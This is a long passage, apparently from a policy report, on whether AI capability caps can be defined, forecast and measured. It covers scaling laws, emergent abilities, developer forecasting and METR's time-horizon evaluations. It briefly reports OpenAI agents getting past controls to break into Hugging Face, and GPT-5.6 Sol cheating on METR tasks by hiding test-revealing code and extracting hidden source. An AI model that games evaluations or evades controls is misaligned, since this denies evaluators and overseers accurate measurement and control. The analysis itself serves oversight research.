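Lewis wrote mainly about claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down. A legal cap requires less, because an inspector only needs to know whether a system is above or below one point. If L is the limit, C is a system's capability, and f is any function that always rises, then f(C) is greater than f(L) exactly when C is greater than L. The logistic curve, the straight line and the Gompertz curve in the earlier example give different distances between scores, but with a limit set at 50%, all three place a score of 88% above the limit and a score of 27% below it. Lewis's central objection, that the units are not equal, therefore matters little for a cap.

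The arbitrary zero is a bigger problem for the rules people want to add to a cap. Miotti's safety factor is a ratio. If scientists found that danger begins at some score and regulators divided it by two, the resulting limit would depend on where the scale's zero was placed. Half of GPT-5's 150 points is 75, which is 55 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Epoch could have kept the points the same size but placed Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50. Half of GPT-5's score would then be 25, only 5 points below Sonnet. To set a limit well below the danger, regulators would have to describe the lower level directly, for instance as the level of a particular older model.

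Other objections apply even if the regulator only needs to rank systems. The most serious is that systems with uneven abilities have no single ranking. Suppose one system has abilities of 5.5, 5.5 and 2.5 on three scales, and another has 4.5 on each. Both average 4.5. A law that bans systems with any ability above 5 would ban only the first, while a law that bans systems with every ability above 4 would ban only the second. Nobody can determine which law is right by measuring more carefully, because the answer depends on what the law is meant to prevent.

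Defining superintelligence as AI that beats people at nearly everything leads to the rule based on a system's weakest abilities. But that rule would allow a system that was far better than any person at AI research and persuasion, and worse than a child at spatial reasoning. People who fear loss of control would probably prefer to limit the strongest abilities, even though this would forbid some narrow tools. That leads back towards a list of maximum scores, like the one in METR's template, or towards limits on chosen dangerous abilities.

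A second difficulty is that the ranking of models can change when the models haven't. Epoch recalculates its whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift without anyone retesting it. This is good practice for a research group, but under a cap, a model that was legal in March could become illegal in June because of results from other companies' models. A regulator could freeze the benchmarks and their estimated difficulties, but models would then become too capable for them to measure. The 18 rubrics would stay usable for longer, since inspectors could write new questions and rate them on the old scales.

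Freezing the tests also fails if the limit lies above every existing model. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and sharpness, Epoch's formula predicts that a model at capability 170 would score 99.4% and one at 180 would score 99.9%. A few wrongly marked questions could reverse their order. To tell them apart, inspectors need benchmarks with a difficulty near the limit, but Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only from models that get some questions right and others wrong.

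The ranking can also fail to match models' real-world capability. Epoch acknowledges that it overestimates some models because their developers optimise for benchmarks, so a model with inflated scores could rank above a more capable one. Under a cap, developers would instead gain from having their models underestimated, and the ranking would become less reliable as more of them hid their models' abilities.

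A regulator could avoid much of this by using an existing model as the limit. The law might forbid any new system that does better than a named reference model on fresh tasks chosen by inspectors. Both models would take the same tasks under the same conditions, so nobody would need units or a formula. Lawmakers would still have to say on how many kinds of task a new system must do better to break the limit. This works only for a limit at or below the level of existing systems, which is where MIRI wants to put its limit. No reference system exists for a cap aimed at superintelligence. The nearest substitute is a comparison with people, like CeSIA's two percentages, and that shows only when a system has passed human performance.

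### Whether intelligence is the right thing to limit

Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, would oppose a cap even if capability could be measured perfectly on one scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control throughout.

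Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially when people use it to compare species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They say that power matters, not intelligence, because power gives people control over their surroundings. People have gained power through knowledge and tools without much change to their biology. On this account, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with humans who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI with people who also have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people.

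Their argument leads them to predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both. If AI did much better on several such tasks, the idea of a general superhuman level would look more useful.

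Narayanan and Kapoor share Lewis's doubts about test scores, and use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling, more than a lawyer's practical skills. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. This error would make a cap too strict, since inspectors would ban systems that do well in exams but poorly at professional work. Supporters of a cap would worry much more about a test that underrated dangerous systems.

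In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that governments could catch them only by watching data centres more and more closely as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 times a year, which is slower than the threefold yearly gain MIRI's researchers assume for recent models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a developer could train Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, for less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most, whereas ControlAI wants twenty.

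They also think that licences would make some risks worse. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and a flaw in a model will affect every product that uses it. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. A few companies would also gain more influence over what people read and believe, and over the rules themselves. In the later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that outside researchers would lose the close access to leading models that safety work requires.

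Most of these points concern enforcement and power, so a better measure of capability would not answer them. ControlAI and MIRI reply to some by proposing that governments track computing power. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, which Kapoor and Narayanan would count as the kind of intrusive control they feared. Both sides think AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. Supporters of a cap want to stop the increase because they doubt that anyone could keep a much more capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do that with audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access, and ordinary computer security. OpenAI's agents got past some controls of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which counts against the critics' confidence. But Hugging Face survived and the companies tightened their controls,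 as one would expect if AI is a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject a cap as illegitimate. They say a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help whichever side is right, which they call resilience, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and a duty to report AI accidents. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. To know when to do so, officials would mostly watch how people use AI and what goes wrong, and they can count accidents without a scale of intelligence.

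## Predicting what a model will do before it is trained

An inspector who has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it needs a forecast, and counting accidents would not help. Developers can already forecast a large model's prediction error quite accurately, but a regulator needs to know the model's abilities.

### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, developers track the model's loss. For each token, or piece of text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Developers average this over many tokens. Perplexity, on which OpenAI wants to base its limits, is e raised to the power of this average, so it measures the same thing on another scale.

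To find out how the loss depends on a developer's choices, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

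N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

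Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. If a developer has ten times as much compute and makes both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger, the two shrinking terms drop to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss drops to 1.86. Perplexity goes from about 6.9 to about 6.5.

These figures are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best values too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants too far. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 for the run with ten times the compute. The two versions' floors differ by 0.13, which is more than the reduction in loss that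 either version predicts from ten times the compute. The corrected formula still supports the practical advice to enlarge the model and its training text at about the same rate, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust.

A regulator could not work out which tasks become possible from even a perfect forecast of the loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a chemistry problem, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The model's chance of producing the right answer rises from under 1% to 37%, but the average loss falls by 0.004. The predicted drop from 1.94 to 1.86 is twenty times as large, so it could reflect twenty such advances, or none if the model has mostly become better at guessing common phrases.

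Training compute alone does not determine a model's loss. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to a 2020 scaling law extrapolated from models that had not finished training.

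### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

By 2022, researchers had noticed that scores on some tasks did not change as smoothly with scale as the loss did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

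On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations. A regulator who had studied only GPT-3 would have expected LaMDA to learn arithmetic with a fifth of the compute it needed.

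The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training method might be the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which showed that greater scale was enough without a new design.

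Techniques can also start to work suddenly. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step made no difference, or hurt performance, until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. An evaluator who tried the technique on a small model would have concluded it was useless.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known public attempt to forecast abilities as well as loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on its own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

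OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming tasks in HumanEval. It divided the problems into six groups according to how well the smaller models did on them, and assumed that within a group the average logarithm of the pass rate shrinks towards zero as a power of compute:

−average log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the logarithm, and a pass rate of 10% would rise to about 32%. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information it had before the run. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

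The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI could estimate a pass rate only for problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a trend can't be extrapolated from zeros. The method therefore can't forecast abilities that earlier models don't have, which are the abilities a cap is meant to catch.

OpenAI gives another example of a failed trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

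These results are still the strongest evidence that developers can forecast a model's abilities from much smaller runs. But OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, and it kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasts. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

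### Whether the jumps were real

A few weeks after the GPT-4 report, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for emergent abilities. It argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time, so a steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden improvement on whole answers.

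Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers scored individual digits instead of the whole answer, the models' ability to add improved gradually and predictably. On this view, a regulator needs a finer scoring method more than a new theory.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss was already improving in small models while the score stayed near chance, but this did not help them predict the compute at which the score would jump. They also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where no answer can be partly right.

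*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then tested the explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. It reports that the ordinary score and two smoother measures, including the probability the model gives to the correct answer, all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

A regulator could forecast a model's loss from a scaling law and use it to predict the model's abilities, but only those with known tipping points. Researchers find a tipping point by training models that go past it, so this method can't predict an ability that no model has yet.

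*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the dispute over emergence, including whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For a cap, the answer depends on which measure matches the harm. A hacker can't break in with an exploit that is 95% complete, so the jump on the pass-or-fail measure reflects a real change for the victim. The finer measure can still give warning if evaluators know what to measure before the ability appears. Apollo Research's list of precursor skills is an attempt to identify what to measure for particular dangers.

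Google DeepMind's safety plan, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), openly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability does not leap ahead when compute and research effort increase gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. The assumption lets DeepMind test its safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few.

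The evidence on emergence supports the assumption of continuity better for general capability than for single skills. Shah and colleagues are concerned with a jump from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete, and nothing like that has happened. Models did, however, learn three-digit arithmetic within a fairly small range of compute. A cap on general capability could therefore rely on continuity by limiting the size of each step, much as METR's template requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

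### Why single tasks are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reported a further obstacle in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute at each stage of scoring, from the raw probability to the final mark.

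On a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer followed compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer with the other options reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring the result as right or wrong reduced the correlation further.

To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, so it picks the correct one. A larger model gives the correct option 6% but one of the wrong options 8%. It gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct option has tripled.

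The Brier score, which takes into account the probability the model gave to every option, followed compute more closely than right-or-wrong marks did. But it did no better than the comparison between options, after which only about 40% of the questions had passed. So choosing a better metric is not enough to make a task predictable, even though it made some of the jumps disappear in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for wrong answers might be achievable. Their models had at most about 13 billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in much larger ones.

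They also cite another group's finding that results on individual tasks are hard to predict, but an average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend. This gives some encouragement for a cap on general capability, because an index with all the faults that Lewis describes may still be easier to forecast than skill at hacking or virology. An insurer can similarly predict how many people in a city will die next year better than whether any one resident will.

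### Forecasting difficult tasks from easy ones

Another approach starts from existing models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. Three combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and the first, a kind of overall average, accounted for nearly 80%.

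The researchers used these three numbers as a model's capabilities, S, and related them to a harder task in two steps:

score on the harder task ≈ σ(β·S + α)

S ≈ θ log C + ν

σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that Epoch AI uses in its index, C is the training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. All families share β and α. Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Within a family, the overall average rose very regularly with the logarithm of compute.

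To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models, all trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With so many models plotted, the jumps in scores turned out to be steep but smooth curves, and the method could often predict where the curves would rise using models that did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. The method also used weaker models' results to predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, acting over many steps.

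The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024. That September, they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the predictions held up. This is better evidence than a fit to old data, since the researchers could not have adjusted the curves to match the newer models' results.

The method uses a model's scores on easy benchmarks, so the model normally has to be trained first. It can forecast an untrained model only if the developer has smaller models, trained with the same recipe, from which to estimate θ and ν. At least a few existing models must also score above chance on the harder task. If these conditions are met, inspectors could run inexpensive tests on a half-trained model and estimate how well it would already do on tests that are slow or dangerous to run.

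Ruan and colleagues also convert each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. If a new model trained with 3 × 10²² operations does as well as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³, it is rated at 10²³ operations. An authority revising a compute cap could use this conversion to estimate how much newer methods have raised the ability a model can reach under the cap.

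### When more training compute stopped meaning a better model

All these forecasts assume that developers will keep improving their models the way they have before. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major AI regulation depended on the belief that more pretraining is the main source of new capabilities. While that was true, a regulator could use the chips and data that went into a new model to guess roughly what sort of advance it would be. But leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion.

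According to the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. To estimate what that should achieve, tmychow fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend, so the scaling relationship had held. But GPT-4.5 was expensive, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

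Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first in its series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. Each earlier GPT had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead started with a smaller model and used much more compute for post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

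A ranking by training compute would have put GPT-5 below the other model, but GPT-5 was clearly stronger on most tests. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but Hoffmann's formula has no term for it. A developer can fit a separate curve to its own reinforcement-learning runs, though the curve will depend on which tasks those runs reward. Skills with answers that a computer can check, such as programming, are the easiest to train this way. These skills, including some that worry regulators, may therefore improve more than a general forecast would suggest.

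A model's ability also depends on how much computing it uses when it runs, so there is no single level to forecast. For example, a user can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time reaches 94%. Ruan and colleagues found that they could forecast the gains from this technique, and from step-by-step reasoning, using weaker models. Forecasters still have to specify how much computing the model will use and which techniques exist. If someone invents a better technique after the model's release, the forecast will be too low.

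*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is close to the threefold yearly gain that MIRI researchers assume. The Chinchilla rule alone was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on model size.

A forecaster can account for such gains if the developer reveals its methods, but an outsider who knows only the compute has to guess how large they are. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old pattern and use more compute than GPT-4.5, so compute may line up with ability again for a time. But a regulator could not have used the scaling laws to predict either the break in the pattern or the return to it, because both depended on where OpenAI thought it was most useful to spend its money.

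### Testing whether developers can predict their own models

A regulator who can't make these forecasts could require developers to make them and check how good they are. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI. Someone who has seen a model's results on one set of tests predicts its results on another set, without running them. Someone who predicts poorly probably also doesn't understand how the model will behave in the real world, where it will face many untested situations.

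Chan describes how this could work under a licensing law:

1. A developer submits a model and its test results for approval.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied questions.
3. The developer's staff enter a monitored room where they cannot use the model, and the regulator describes the new tests to them in detail.
4. For each test, they answer yes or no to whether the model will succeed.
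5. The regulator compares their answers with what the model actually does.

If the developer's predictions are little better than guesses, the regulator can require more tests or stricter monitoring, or block the model's release or further training until the predictions improve.

A high score on a few tests can be luck. A person tossing a coin would get 14 or more of 20 yes-or-no questions right about one time in 17, but would almost never get 70 of 100 right. The percentage of correct predictions can also overstate how well a developer understands its model. If the model fails 90 of 100 hard tests, someone who always predicts failure scores 90%. Chan proposes comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. A developer who cannot beat this group has shown no special understanding of its own model.

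Chan would judge a forecast that is too low more harshly than one that is too high, since an underestimated model can do more damage. But if the penalty is lopsided, developers will inflate their forecasts to be safe. He suggests that the regulator also judge the reasoning behind each prediction and look for developers who repeatedly overestimate.

To enforce a cap, a regulator would have to move the forecasting to before the training run. The developer would deposit a sealed forecast of the model's scores, including the chance that it exceeds the limit, along with the smaller runs the forecast is based on. After training, inspectors would open the forecast and test the model. A developer with a good forecasting record might be allowed a larger step next time, while one with a bad record would have to take smaller steps. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily with GPT-4. Its public account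 of how it judged Astra's hacking ability three years later describes tests on the model itself.

Chan worries mostly that developers will cheat by running the tests in advance. If a developer needs a forecast below the limit to get permission to train, it also has a reason to forecast low, and later to want low scores that confirm the forecast. The regulator would have to run the tests itself and make its own effort to draw out the model's best performance.

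Chan lists objections to asking developers to predict test results. One is that a regulator might learn more by running a wider range of tests instead. That is a good objection for a model that exists, but a model can't be tested before it is trained. He also says that people may be so bad at predicting test results that scoring individual developers on their predictions would reveal little.

### How expert forecasts have turned out

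Outside forecasters have a poor record on this and have mostly guessed too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores that any AI would reach by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the best result was 50.3%, and about 57% on MMLU, where Chinchilla reached 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers handle deliberately altered images.

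The score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model. Its developers trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, had it reason step by step, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Forecasters who extended the trend in earlier scores could not have accounted for that combination.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, to forecast AI benchmark scores for 2025. The experts gave a 20–25% chance to the scores that AI went on to reach on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the superforecasters gave less than 10%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

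A regulator who had relied on these forecasters would have approved training runs expecting much weaker results than they produced. The forecasters' task was harder than a developer's in one respect, since they had to guess how much every company would spend and which methods it would invent. A developer forecasting its own next model knows its budget and training method. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show how much that knowledge can help, at least on problems that its small models could already sometimes solve.

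## Measuring a trained model close to a limit

Once a developer has trained a model, an inspector can test it instead of forecasting what it will do. Even a large measurement error won't change the verdict on a model far below the limit, but a small one can if the model is close to it. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, is least reliable for the strongest models.

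### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's suite had grown to 228 tasks by early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The tasks range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a professional up to 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

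METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one slow person has less effect. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.3 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

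According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff give the model tools and a scaffold, try different set-ups on a few practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough computing budget to finish. These steps take at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

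ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. α is the model's overall strength, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. If α is 3 and β is 0.4, log₂(t) is 7.5 and the time horizon is about 181 minutes, or three hours. The model would then complete 74% of half-hour tasks and 31% of 12-hour tasks. At a success rate of 80% the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is 16 minutes.

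METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A one-hour limit would prohibit the model if the law used the 50% rate but allow it if the law used the 80% rate.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time. Independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Repeating a task therefore gives METR less information than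 adding a new one.

### Where the tasks run out

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's figure suggested that progress had accelerated, but Lee points out that this could have been a statistical artefact.

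In January, METR (2026) raised the number of long tasks (eight hours or more) in the suite from 14 to 31, and changed or removed faulty ones. The larger suite was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take people that long. If METR estimated the horizon from those five alone, using the slope of 0.4 from the earlier example, a model that completed two of them would have a horizon of about 8 hours, and a model that completed three would have one of about 32 hours. METR actually fits its curve to every task, so a single result has less effect than this, but the top of the curve still depends on very few tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16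 hours are unreliable with this suite.

If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested, the interval for Mythos Preview covers nearly 11 months of progress. The interval also leaves out some kinds of error. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 models with a curve that can bend to fit the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

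Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's formula did, on all 12 of their measures. Their estimates differed substantially from METR's for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, which is reassuring about recent measurements. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line.

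If a legal limit fell on a flat stretch of the curve, a tiny improvement in ability could add hours to a model's horizon and make the model illegal. On a steep stretch, a model could improve a great deal while its horizon barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. A regulator could use them to avoid the flat stretch, but would lose the familiar unit, hours of work, that makes time horizons popular.

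### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ended up with three very different numbers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. It sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three ways of scoring these runs:

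| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model.

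Scoring a cheating run as a failure can make the model look too weak, because the model may also be able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, although breaking into a hidden test also takes skill. Excluding the run avoids both mistakes, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

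METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Two inspectors using the same tasks and scoring rule could therefore get different time horizons because one forbade shortcuts more clearly.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was reasonable for a voluntary evaluation, but an inspector enforcing a cap could hardly rely on the developer's own scores. Nor could the inspector use the trend to tell whether a model had departed from it.

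### What METR has measured since June

In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five difficult tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

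METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

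The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. This lets the suite measure more capable models, but timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If four people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Some of the four may also fail, which leaves fewer times to average. As tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of their length.

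Some of the new tasks require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. No computer can check whether a research idea is good, so developers cannot easily train this skill by reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at the time horizon would miss how far the models lag in judgement.

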